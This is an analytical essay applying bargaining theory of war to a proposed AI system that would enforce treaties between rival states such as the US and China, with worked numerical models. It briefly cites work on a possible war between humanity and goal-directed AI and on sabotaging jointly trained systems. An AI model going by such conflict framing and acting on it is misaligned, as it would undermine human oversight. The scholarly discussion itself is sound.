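# Whether an Impartial Machine Enforcer Would Remove the Causes of Arms Races and War

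## Why rivals arm and fight, and what a machine enforcer would do

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. It tries to explain why rivals fight even though they know war is destructive and would accept a decent settlement. One of its main explanations is that no authority stands above states to hold them to their promises. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose filling that gap with a machine enforcer, which nobody has built. This would be an AI system that rivals authorise to check compliance with an agreement and punish breaches, and that has the means to do both. It would be impartial in the narrow sense that it would apply the agreed rules in the same way whichever party gained, even if the rules themselves favoured one party.

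The rivalry between the United States and China is the obvious present-day case. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he reportedly asked whether their countries could overcome the "Thucydides trap". Pritchard (2026) explains in *What is the 'Thucydides trap' Xi warned Trump about?* that the political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase in the early 2010s. It describes how two powers can drift towards war when an existing superpower grows anxious about an emerging one, and is named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

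### The puzzle of a costly war

The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that fighting uses up lives and money whoever wins, so both governments would be better off writing the eventual outcome into a treaty beforehand. Saying that each government expected its gains to outweigh its losses therefore explains much less than it appears to. An explanation must also show why rational leaders missed a prewar deal that both would have preferred.

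Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks both are important in practice. They limit the case for a machine enforcer, since a system meant for rational governments may do little to restrain a ruler who misjudges the odds out of vanity.

Take two states, A and B, in dispute over a prize worth 1, say a stretch of territory. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. A's expected return from fighting is

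0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

and B's is the same. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than fighting would. That interval is the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is simply the sum of the two costs: a war here would throw away 0.2, and that 0.2 is what makes a deal possible.

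The result holds even when one side is much stronger. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that even a state certain to lose has some leverage. If A is sure to win, war is worth 0.9 to A, so B might keep as much as a tenth of the prize in return for not fighting. The result also doesn't depend on where the border lies today. Suppose A holds 0.7 of the territory and B holds 0.3, and war is worth 0.4 to each. B would rather fight than accept the existing border, but A will cede territory until B has enough to stay at peace. The two sides can never both prefer war to the existing border, because their returns from war add up to 0.8 and the territory is worth 1.

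This rests on several assumptions. There is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. The prize can be divided finely, and each state acts as a single calculating player. The costs of war are also measured as shares of the prize. A cost of 0.1 means a tenth of whatever the sides are fighting over, so the same physical destruction counts for less when the prize is larger.

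Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, wrote that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon replies that the lack of a world government permits war but doesn't explain why anyone would choose something so wasteful. On his account, an enforcer would help only where a lack of enforcement keeps rivals from settling within the bargaining range. Other obstacles can also prevent a settlement, so an enforcer alone might not end war.

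### What keeps rivals out of the bargaining range

An information problem arises when each side knows its own strength or resolve and gains by misstating it. If A and B each believed they would win seven times in ten, each would value war at 0.6, and no split gives both of them 0.6. Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot account for this, because two rational governments could pool what they know, reach a shared estimate and find a split both prefer to war. They hold back because a state gets a better offer by exaggerating its resolve and may lose its strengths by revealing them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and used an account of the war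 plan to defeat it.

Hidden resolve can bring war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.4, equally likely as far as A can tell, and A makes a single final demand. If A demands 0.6, B gives way in either case, so A gets 0.6. If A demands 0.9, a high-cost B gives way but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 0.4. Demanding 0.9 gets A 0.65 on average, so a rational A makes that demand and accepts an even chance of war. Asking B about its costs would not help, since B would give whichever answer drew the smaller demand. States can make such claims believable by taking expensive steps, such as mobilising troops or building weapons, but those steps also make a crisis dangerous.

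In a commitment problem, a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon pictures two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than face a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. In the base case, suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. A surprise attack is then worth 0.55 after the costs of war, and each side needs at least that much to leave the other alone. Together they need 1.1, but the total at stake is only 1. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large, and thinks they usually do their harm by narrowing the range of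 acceptable settlements and making other problems worse. He gives more weight to power shifts, in which a rising state cannot commit to not using its greater strength later (Robert Powell later put such shifts at the centre of the theory). Territory that is a source of strength causes a similar problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

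An indivisible stake is a disputed good that the parties cannot or will not split. If one side must get all of it, the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, both outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6. Fearon accepts the logic but finds this the least convincing of his explanations. Governments can usually offer money or a concession in another dispute in return, and failing that they could take turns or draw lots. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Alternating kings would have been possible in principle, but domestic politics would have ruled it out. If the obstacle is what a public will tolerate, it is not obvious how an armed machine could remove it.

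### Why arming raises the same puzzle

Suppose A and B each spend 0.05 on weapons that cancel out, leaving the odds even. Each would be better off by 0.05 if neither had armed, just as each would be better off accepting the expected result of a war without fighting it. But if A alone disarms, the odds move against A, and A has little reason to trust B's promise not to exploit the change once A's weapons are gone. Neither side can be sure how much the other has built, either. These same two problems also stand in the way of peace.

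Arms can also make peace too expensive. The base model assumes that peace costs nothing, and Slantchev counts the failure of that assumption as a further reason for war. Suppose each side must spend 0.12 over the years to deter the other. An even split then leaves each with 0.38, less than the 0.4 from fighting once and ending the threat. No other split would make both sides prefer peace, because they spend 0.24 on arms in total and the war costs total only 0.2. Both would prefer an even split to war if they disarmed and someone could enforce the agreement.

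The race to build advanced AI is the current example. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The case for restraint depends mainly on this condition, because a treaty may be best for each state if both keep it, but bad for a state that honours it alone. Wagman would meet the condition with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

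Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the bargaining model to the same race and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, so AI strength is easier to hide than tanks. The commitment problem looks even worse, because Delaney puts the chance above 50% that a state which built artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on its own would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold it to earlier promises. Rivals who expect this have a reason to attack first. One reader who had investigated the question put the chance under 10%, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. If the reader is right, the case for a pre-emptive attack is far weaker, and so is part of the case for an enforcer.

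### The jobs of an enforcer

An enforcer has four jobs, and a machine might manage some of them and fail at others. The enforcer inspects the parties to find out whether they are keeping the agreement. It keeps secrets, taking in confidential facts, such as a war plan or the true number of missiles, and using them without passing them on. It judges what the terms require, whether someone has broken them, or who should get what. It punishes a party that breaks the agreement by making that party worse off.

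Punishment addresses commitment problems. In the first-strike example, a surprise attack yielded 0.55 and an even split 0.5, so any expected penalty above 0.05 is enough to keep the peace. If the enforcer catches and punishes only half of all attacks, the penalty must exceed 0.1. The enforcer must also be able to punish a state that has just won a war, which is why the boldest proposals put weapons under the machine's control. Inspection supports punishment by establishing whether a violation has occurred. Keeping secrets could help with information problems. If both sides told the machine the truth, it could look for a split in the bargaining range without telling either what the other had disclosed, but they might not tell it the truth. Judgement helps when the parties cannot agree on how to divide a stake or on what their own treaty means.

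Different third parties combine these jobs differently.

| Role | Inspects | Keeps secrets | Judges | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes | Sometimes | No, reports what it finds | No |
| Mediator | No | Usually | Recommends terms that either side may refuse | No |
| Arbitrator | Hears evidence | Sometimes | Sets terms that bind those who agreed to take part | No |
| Enforcer | Yes | Where inspection requires it | Decides whether a breach has occurred | Yes |

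An arbitrator's terms bind the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept them, but the arbitrator can do nothing if one of them then refuses to comply. So a machine that judges well does not solve a commitment problem just by judging. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that advanced AI could serve as a "mutually trusted arbiter" on questions that are otherwise hard to resolve, such as which moral view is correct. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A party that cares most about having resources if a particular moral view proves right could trade for more influence in that case. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* acknowledges that a power-sharing deal between states would also need much stronger means of enforcing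 international agreements than exist now.

Delaney raises the possibility of a superintelligence unwilling to help its own host country disempower other nations. This would require no central enforcer, because the restraint would be built into the weapon itself.

### The case for handing over hard power

The most ambitious version of the proposal gives a single AI system all four jobs permanently. It starts from the premise that military competition uses up resources that every rival would rather spend on something else. Citizens of a state can sign contracts with strangers because courts and police enforce them. States have sometimes created a similar authority over themselves, as when the American states federated and gave control of armed force to a new government, or when the members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty. But rival great powers have never trusted a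 global institution with enough force to bind them.

Powerful AI might be such an institution. It could control weapons under a fixed set of rules, and its makers might be able to give strong guarantees that it would keep following them, which no human institution can do. Rivals could train the system together, keep it in joint custody and inspect its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior). It could receive and check private information without leaking it. It would also outlast the governments that signed the agreement, so their promises would no longer depend on who held office twenty years later. According to this argument, rivals with such a guarantor would trade their hard power (armed force and the ability to coerce) for a settled share of whatever is at stake. The first agreements could be small, and parties content with the results would have reason to extend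 them until little was left to fight over.

This is speculation, and its central premise is the guarantee. Inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how the model will behave, someone could sabotage a jointly trained system, and every tool for checking the machine needs checking too. Supporters answer that rivals need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative, though how much they need depends on how bad the alternative looks. A government might also forbid its AI systems to bargain, or value its rival's losses for their own sake. If A and B each counted the other's loss as an equal gain to itself, war would be no worse for either than an even split, so there would be no surplus to make a settlement attractive.

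A permanent enforcer also raises a moral problem, because it would preserve terms that reflect the distribution of power on the day of signing. Two rulers could agree to terms that harm their own citizens, and the machine could enforce them impartially.

Critics of the proposal also point to timing. As the stakes rise, a government may find the risk of losing intolerable and attack before any trustworthy machine exists. The base model partly quantifies this worry. If the prize grows tenfold while the total destruction stays the same, the destruction each side suffers falls from 0.1 of the prize to 0.01, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.49–0.51. The range then disappears if each side overrates its chances by more than one percentage point, rather than more than ten.

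Some factors have the opposite effect. A nuclear war might destroy much of what the states are fighting over, in which case the damage grows with the stakes and the bargaining range stays wide. Fast change also gives governments a reason to negotiate early, while they still have something to bargain with. Or one state may outgrow the rest before anyone signs an agreement. The outcome depends on whether the means of making agreements improve faster than the temptation to strike grows, which the model does not determine.

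The first remaining question is which causes of war and arming an impartial machine enforcer would remove if it existed. The second is whether rivals who do not yet trust each other would create one and submit to it. Both gunslingers would be safer under a sheriff, but each might still refuse to give up his gun first.

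## Theory: promises that a shift in power undoes

An enforcer looks most useful where one rival is growing stronger, because the promise that would keep the peace is one the growing side will later want to break. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this one difficulty lies behind several causes of war that Fearon had listed separately: preventive war, the surprise attack, and the quarrel over territory that is itself a source of strength. (Powell counts indivisible stakes as commitment problems too, since rivals could draw lots if someone held the loser to the result.)

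The main competing explanation is hidden information, but Powell objects that some wars begin, or continue, after most of the uncertainty has gone. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell accepts that Hitler might have delayed the war if he had known that Britain would stand firm, but thinks he would have fought eventually. A machine that only helped the two governments understand each other would probably not have prevented that war.

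### How a growing rival loses the power to promise

In a simple model, two states divide something that yields a new return every period, such as the revenue of a province. Either can go to war at any time and lock in an expected share of all future returns, but war destroys some of those returns. State A is stronger today, and state B is gaining power. To keep A from attacking, B must offer at least what A could get by fighting. B can offer all of today's return, but its promises about future returns are less credible, because A knows that once B is strong, it will never accept less than it could then win by force.

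Write M_A(t) and M_B(t) for what each side can secure by fighting at time t, V for the value of the whole stream of returns, and δ for the weight that both sides put on the next period compared with this one. Powell's condition for war is

δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left-hand side is the growth, over one period, in what B can take by force. The right-hand side is the surplus left after each side receives what it could get by fighting, which is the amount the two sides save by not fighting. War occurs when the growth exceeds the surplus.

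For example, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Both periods count equally, and whoever wins a war holds the prize from then on. A wins with probability 0.8 if it fights now but only 0.2 if it waits. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting now is therefore worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 1.4 and 1.8 over the two periods is at least as good as war for both sides.

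They will not reach one. In the second period, fighting is worth only 0.1 to A, so B can offer just 0.1. Even if B hands over the entire prize in the first period, A can expect no more than 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than the 1.4 it expects from attacking, so it attacks. A would attack even if it were a much better bargainer than B, because B could get 0.7 in the second period by fighting. That leaves at most 0.3 for A, for a total of 1.3, which is still less than 1.4. In terms of Powell's condition, B's fighting value rises by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.4.

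The condition is simpler when the returns go on indefinitely and both sides are very patient. A attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. If a war destroys a fifth of the prize, A attacks when the rise is more than 25 percentage points.

A shift in power that would cause war if it happened all at once may be harmless if it takes decades. However, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, add repeated spending on arms to an earlier model by Powell and find that long, slow shifts can also end in preventive war, even when both sides know everything relevant.

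### The size and timing of penalties

Now suppose an enforcer can punish B in the second period, and the treaty gives A 0.8 in each period, in line with A's present strength. In the second period, B receives 0.2 under the treaty but could get 0.9 by breaking it. To deter B, the penalty must exceed 0.7, which is most of the prize's value.

A different schedule needs much less force. If B gives A 1 now and 0.4 later, A gets 1.4, the same as it would get from war, and slightly more would make it prefer peace. B keeps 0.6 in the second period, so it would gain only 0.3 by breaking the treaty, and any penalty above 0.3 is enough to deter it. Part of the reduction in force arises because the second treaty gives A less overall, so that effect should be separated from the effect of the schedule.

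| A receives now | A receives later | A's total | Penalty on B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Early payment alone cuts the necessary penalty by 0.2 at the higher total and by 0.3 at the lower one, so the timing of payments can replace some enforcement. If B had enough cash, early payment could replace all enforcement. After paying 1.3 at once, B would owe A only 0.1 later, which A could get by fighting anyway. But the prize yields only 1 per period, and B would struggle to borrow the difference because a lender would have to trust the same promise that A doesn't.

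If B pays early, A is still the stronger side when it receives the money and might attack anyway. The two-period model rules this out by assuming that each period ends in either a deal or a war. Real states aren't bound by that assumption, so the enforcer would have to restrain A first and B afterwards.

### Guaranteeing the terms or stopping the shift

An enforcer could instead limit how strong B becomes, without enforcing the payments. Suppose it holds B's later chance of winning to 0.5 instead of 0.8. Fighting in the second period would then be worth 0.4 to A, so B would have to offer A that much even if no one enforced the division. Together with a payment of 1 now, this gives A the 1.4 it needs. The enforcer can therefore let B grow stronger than it is now, up to that limit.

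B would still be tempted to cheat. Under the cap it keeps 0.6 in the second period, but it could take 0.9 by breaking out, so the gain is again 0.3. But building up strength takes time, so an enforcer that catches B early faces a weak state, while one that guarantees the payments has to confront B after it has become strong.

In some models, rivals can avoid war over a shift in power without an enforcer. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over the sources of their power. States do make such bargains, for instance when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which a state chooses, rather than from economic growth. The threat of preventive war is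 enough to deter an investment that the rival can see. But if the investment is hidden, a state may hope to finish arming before its rival reacts, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment. Frendem and colleagues likewise find that a "grand bargain" backed by the declining side's threat of war can hold where older models predict fighting, although war is also a possible outcome in their model.

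These results weaken the case for arming the machine. When A can see what B is building and is still strong enough to stop it, a monitor that reports honestly might achieve most of what an armed enforcer would. An armed enforcer adds more when A's threat is weak, or when carrying it out would be so destructive that B doubts A would do it.

The main objection to stopping a shift is that it may forgo economic gains. A cap wastes nothing in the example, where the prize stays at 1 whatever happens, but a technology that strengthens B's army may also enrich B and everyone who trades with it. A guarantee of terms lets the growth go ahead but needs a far more powerful guarantor. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals, and proposes a cap on gains in AI capability so that neither party faces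 a sudden change in the other's strength. Some laboratory evidence also suggests that smaller shifts are safer. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game much like the one above and saw fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

### First strikes

Powell argues that the advantage of a surprise attack also creates a shift in power, because a state that chooses to bargain gives up the chance to strike first and lets its rival have it. If a side wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.25 when its rival does, a day spent negotiating can lower its chances by 50 percentage points.

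With a single prize of 1 and war costs of 0.1 for each side, attacking first is then worth 0.65, compared with 0.5 from an even split. A penalty above 0.15 is therefore enough to keep the peace if it is certain to be imposed. This penalty is much smaller than most of those in the two-period case, and the enforcer does not need to outgrow either side.

The enforcer does have to survive the attack, and a state planning a surprise strike has every reason to target it. If the strike has an even chance of disabling the enforcer, the penalty must exceed 0.3. If the enforcer punishes only attackers who win, the loss it imposes on them must exceed 0.2, since a quarter of attackers lose and escape punishment. An enforcer that could take back everything the winner had seized would easily meet that requirement, because the attacker would bear the damage of the war and keep nothing. But it would have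 to act before the winner had fortified its gains or used the captured resources against it.

Demilitarised zones and better-protected forces address the same problem by reducing the advantage of striking first. If a first strike raised the chance of winning only to 0.6, it would be worth 0.5, no more than the even split, so deterring it would not require punishment.

### Ground that makes its owner stronger

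Besides Finland's islands, Powell gives two other examples of territory that strengthens whoever gains it: Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. A later model by Fearon shows that refusing the first demand, as the Finns did, is often not worth a war. If each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the stronger bargainer asks for a little at a time, never more than the other side would give up to avoid a war. The weaker side steadily loses ground, but fighting never becomes worthwhile.

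War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a border moves across a mountain pass or a river. How large the jump must be depends on which side dictates the terms. Powell shows that if the side being asked to give up land dictates them, it will fight only over a jump of at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If the side demanding the land dictates the terms, a jump of any size can be enough for war between very patient states.

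An enforcer could help here without punishing later demands. It could let the pass change hands but keep troops and guns off it, so that the new owner gained the land but not the military advantage. This would not help a state that loses territory piece by piece, because each transfer is peaceful and the state consents to it.

### Rulers who gain from war

Powell also applies the idea of a power shift to politics within a state. Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of keeping office in peacetime but a 90% chance after a victorious war, and that whoever holds office must give the opposing faction a tenth of the country's resources. The two countries are equally matched, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The ruler would need about 66% of the prize to forgo war, but the foreign state will concede no more than 60%, so they reach no deal even though both countries would be better off with one.

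The ruler's domestic opponents would let him stay in office to avoid the war, but they can't commit to it. An enforcer that punishes the country may not deter him, because other people would bear much of the loss. It would have to threaten him personally or guarantee his position at home, and few people would want a machine that keeps rulers in office.

### What it takes to hold a rising state

The two-period case assumes that the enforcer can still impose the penalty of 0.3 in the second period. A force that could easily have hurt B at the start may be too weak to do so later, and if A expects this, it will attack while it can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "power shift problem" in a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about advanced AI. A penalty must outweigh what the leader would gain from exploiting its lead, and sums that look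 huge today may look trivial after very rapid growth. A fixed fine written into the treaty is therefore not enough, and the enforcer's force has to grow along with the shift.

The easiest way to make the enforcer grow is to supply it from whatever is making B strong, such as B's factories or data centres, but then B can cut off the supply. If the enforcer depends on A instead, it declines with A, and B has good reason to see it as A's weapon. Several countries could supply it jointly, which would make it harder to capture but give more governments a chance to obstruct it. The enforcer's need to keep up with B therefore conflicts with its independence, though this doesn't show that independence is impossible.

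The speed of enforcement matters because a breach may give B the means to defeat the enforcer. Even an overwhelming penalty is useless if it comes after B has those means. Under an agreement to pause AI development, the time available to respond depends heavily on what inspectors can see and how fast a cheater can progress.

### When peace costs more than war

Powell's other explanation for war, the expense of permanent deterrence, does not require a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of staying ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict in return. He expected this readiness to deter an attack, but feared that if the expense went on indefinitely it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

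Let m_A and m_B be the shares of the two states' combined resources that go on arms each period, and d the share that a war would destroy. For very patient states, Powell finds that at least one side prefers war when

d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d) × G

where G is the gap between A's chance of winning if A rearms for an attack and its chance if B does. Suppose each side spends 0.08, war destroys 0.2, and the side that prepares an attack wins with probability 0.55. Then G is 0.1, and the right-hand side comes to 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. Peace is too expensive, although the arms bill alone would not have made it so.

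The most straightforward benefit of an enforcer that took over the job of deterrence may be that both states could cut their military spending. The enforcer would have to be cheap, since its upkeep is a permanent cost of peace. Disarmament can also raise the last term, because a state that secretly rearms gains a bigger advantage when both armies are small. Suppose the two states cut their total bill to 0.08, including the enforcer's upkeep, but G rises to 0.3. The right-hand side is now 0.32, and war is more tempting than before. Disarmament saves money only if the enforcer also catches or punishes the state that rearms.

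### A decisive lead in AI

Delaney fears a power shift of the most extreme kind, in which superintelligence frees its owner from every earlier promise. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this scenario into steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the essay gives a 60% chance that it would set American AI development back by at least six months, most probably through cyberattacks or sabotage, with missile strikes much less likely. If China acted, the essay gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three steps happen. They also imply about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States presses on, which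 is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

A machine enforcer would be no better placed than a treaty to restrain such a leader. If it could still punish the leader, the lead would not be decisive. If it couldn't, its guarantee would be worthless. That leaves an enforcer that stops the lead from arising, or one inside the leading system itself. Delaney's idea of a superintelligence that refuses to help disempower other nations is of the latter kind, and the later essay adds that it must also block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Such a safeguard would grow with the shift automatically. It would not be independent, because the leader would have trained it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would tie its hands so tightly. (A leading state might also pledge restraint, which raises the separate question of why anyone would believe it.)

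All this assumes that a decisive lead is possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would require a leap in military capability too sudden for rivals to match and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that anyone could achieve this. Fearon goes further, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. The operation would have thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has less than 2% of China's population, yet its nuclear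 weapons make it very hard to invade. On Fearon's view, AI might make a country far richer and its army far better without giving it the power to conquer a nuclear rival.

In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons keep the peace only as long as both sides expect them to go on working. Under the condition Δ(1 − d) > d, no shift is large enough to justify a preventive war that would destroy half the prize or more, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. But that condition assumes that a later war would be equally destructive. Suppose the odds are even today, a war now would destroy four-fifths of the prize, and the leader will soon be able to win with certainty and without damage. The declining side can expect nothing if it waits and a tenth of the prize if it fights now (half of the remaining fifth), so it fights.

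Limited attacks are a more awkward case for Fearon's argument. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might strike data centres and chip factories, believing the conflict would stay contained. The attacker might lose little compared with what is at stake, and then even a modest expected shift in power would be reason enough to strike. But sabotage only delays a shift, and the attacker might have to repeat it. An enforcer might be more useful against this kind of attack than against all-out war, which nuclear weapons already deter.

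Governments will also act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that the mere fear of a disarming AI could prompt an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes an exercise in which participants who thought advanced AI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. Two readers of Delaney's first essay expected governments to react less aggressively. One thought they would be too sceptical of a decisive advantage to attack over it. The other thought they would see advanced AI mostly as a commercial product and react as they had to the spread of computers rather than to nuclear weapons.

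Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for judging the pressures for preventive attack. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly has a motive to attack because it expects its rivals to catch up and its relative power to decline. An enforcer would then have to prevent attacks by the leader as well as by its rivals.

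Hidden progress is the hardest problem for any of these arrangements. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that a rival might attack without proof of a breakthrough. If so, a heavy penalty on breakthroughs will reassure the rival only if it also believes the enforcer would have noticed one. In the AI case, the enforcer's ability to convince rivals that no breakthrough has occurred may matter more than its weapons.

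## Theory: hidden strength and a confidential machine

An enforcer that punishes cheats does not prevent a war that begins because one side has misjudged the other, and states work hard to cause such misjudgements. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2014) mentions the fake missiles that jets carried in Soviet parades and the cardboard tanks that Serbians put in their towns during NATO air strikes. States bluff like this to win better offers, which makes even their true claims hard to believe.

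A third party might get more honest answers by hearing each side in private. The economist Roger Myerson showed why this could work even if the third party has no money, no weapons and no information of its own. A weak state risks less by admitting its weakness to a third party that will not always tell the other side.

### A worked case

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applies the idea to war. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own type, though both know how common strong sides are. War shrinks the prize. Two sides of the same type can expect equal shares of what remains, while a strong side can expect more than half against a weak one. Each side privately reports its type to a mediator, who then either recommends a division or walks away. If the mediator walks away or either side rejects the division, the two sides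 fight.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, who tested the scheme on people, use a version with simple numbers. War shrinks the prize to 0.7, a strong side takes all of that from a weak one, and half of all sides are strong. Two sides of equal strength get 0.35 each if they fight. A strong side that does not know its opponent's type therefore values war at

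0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525

and a weak side values it at 0.175. Equal shares would suit every weak side, but a strong side would rather fight.

A mediator who always found a settlement could not solve this. If war never happened, what a side received would depend only on its report, so weak and strong sides would both give whichever report got them more. Everyone would then average 0.5, which is less than a strong side can get by fighting. The mediator therefore has to penalize false claims of strength. War does this, because a strong side gets 0.35 from fighting another strong side, whereas a weak side pretending to be strong gets nothing.

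So the best scheme sometimes lets two sides fight when both report strength. The mediator recommends equal shares to such a pair with probability y and otherwise walks away. When one side reports strength and the other weakness, the mediator recommends equal shares with probability x and otherwise gives the strong side 0.7, the least it would accept if it knew its opponent was weak. Two sides that both report weakness always get half each.

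A weak side must do at least as well by telling the truth (on the left) as by claiming to be strong (on the right):

0.4 + 0.1x ≥ 0.35 − 0.1x + 0.25y

This simplifies to y ≤ 0.2 + 0.8x. A strong side that receives a recommendation of half must also be willing to accept it. It cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, so it compares half with the average result of fighting:

0.5(x + y) ≥ 0.7x + 0.35y

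This simplifies to x ≤ 0.75y. The largest y that meets both conditions is 1/2, with x at 3/8.

| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends half each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 5/8, half each with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Recommends half each with probability 1/2, walks away with probability 1/2 |

A quarter of all pairs consist of two strong sides, and half of those fight. The chance of war is therefore 1/8 and the chance of peace 7/8.

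A weak side expects 0.4375 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie. A strong side that is offered half believes there is a 3/7 chance that its opponent is weak, which makes fighting worth 0.5, so it has no reason to refuse. Across all the recommendations it might receive, a strong side averages 0.525, the same as from war, so the weak sides get the whole benefit of the scheme.

If the two sides talked to each other directly, a strong side would know when it faced a weak one and would never accept half. In that case x would be 0 and y could be at most 0.2, so the best chance of peace would fall to 4/5 because the mediator's secrecy would be lost.

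Secrecy doesn't always help. When only a third of sides are strong, a strong side offered half would fight, because it would think its opponent likely enough to be weak to make war worthwhile. The mediator then has to give strong sides a 0.7 share or walk away, and does no better than direct talks. The chance of peace also falls, to 7/9, even though fewer sides are strong. Bluffing is more tempting when most opponents are weak, so the mediator must walk away more often to discourage it. Once more than four sides in seven are strong, even strong sides prefer half to the risk of war, and no mediator is needed.

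The 7/8 scheme is also fragile, because strong sides are exactly indifferent between accepting half and fighting, and weak sides between honesty and lying. If a few weak sides lie, half becomes slightly worse than fighting for a strong side, and it should refuse. A designer could make strong sides clearly prefer half by recommending it to 30% of unequal pairs instead of 37.5%, and making no recommendation to 56% of strong pairs. This would lower the chance of peace only to 86%, though weak sides would still be indifferent.

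### What binding power adds

Hörner and colleagues prove that the best arbitrator in their model, whose terms bind both sides, achieves the same chance of peace as the best mediator. This holds even though the arbitrator can give a strong side 0.625 against a weak one and hold it to that after it learns that it could get 0.7 by fighting.

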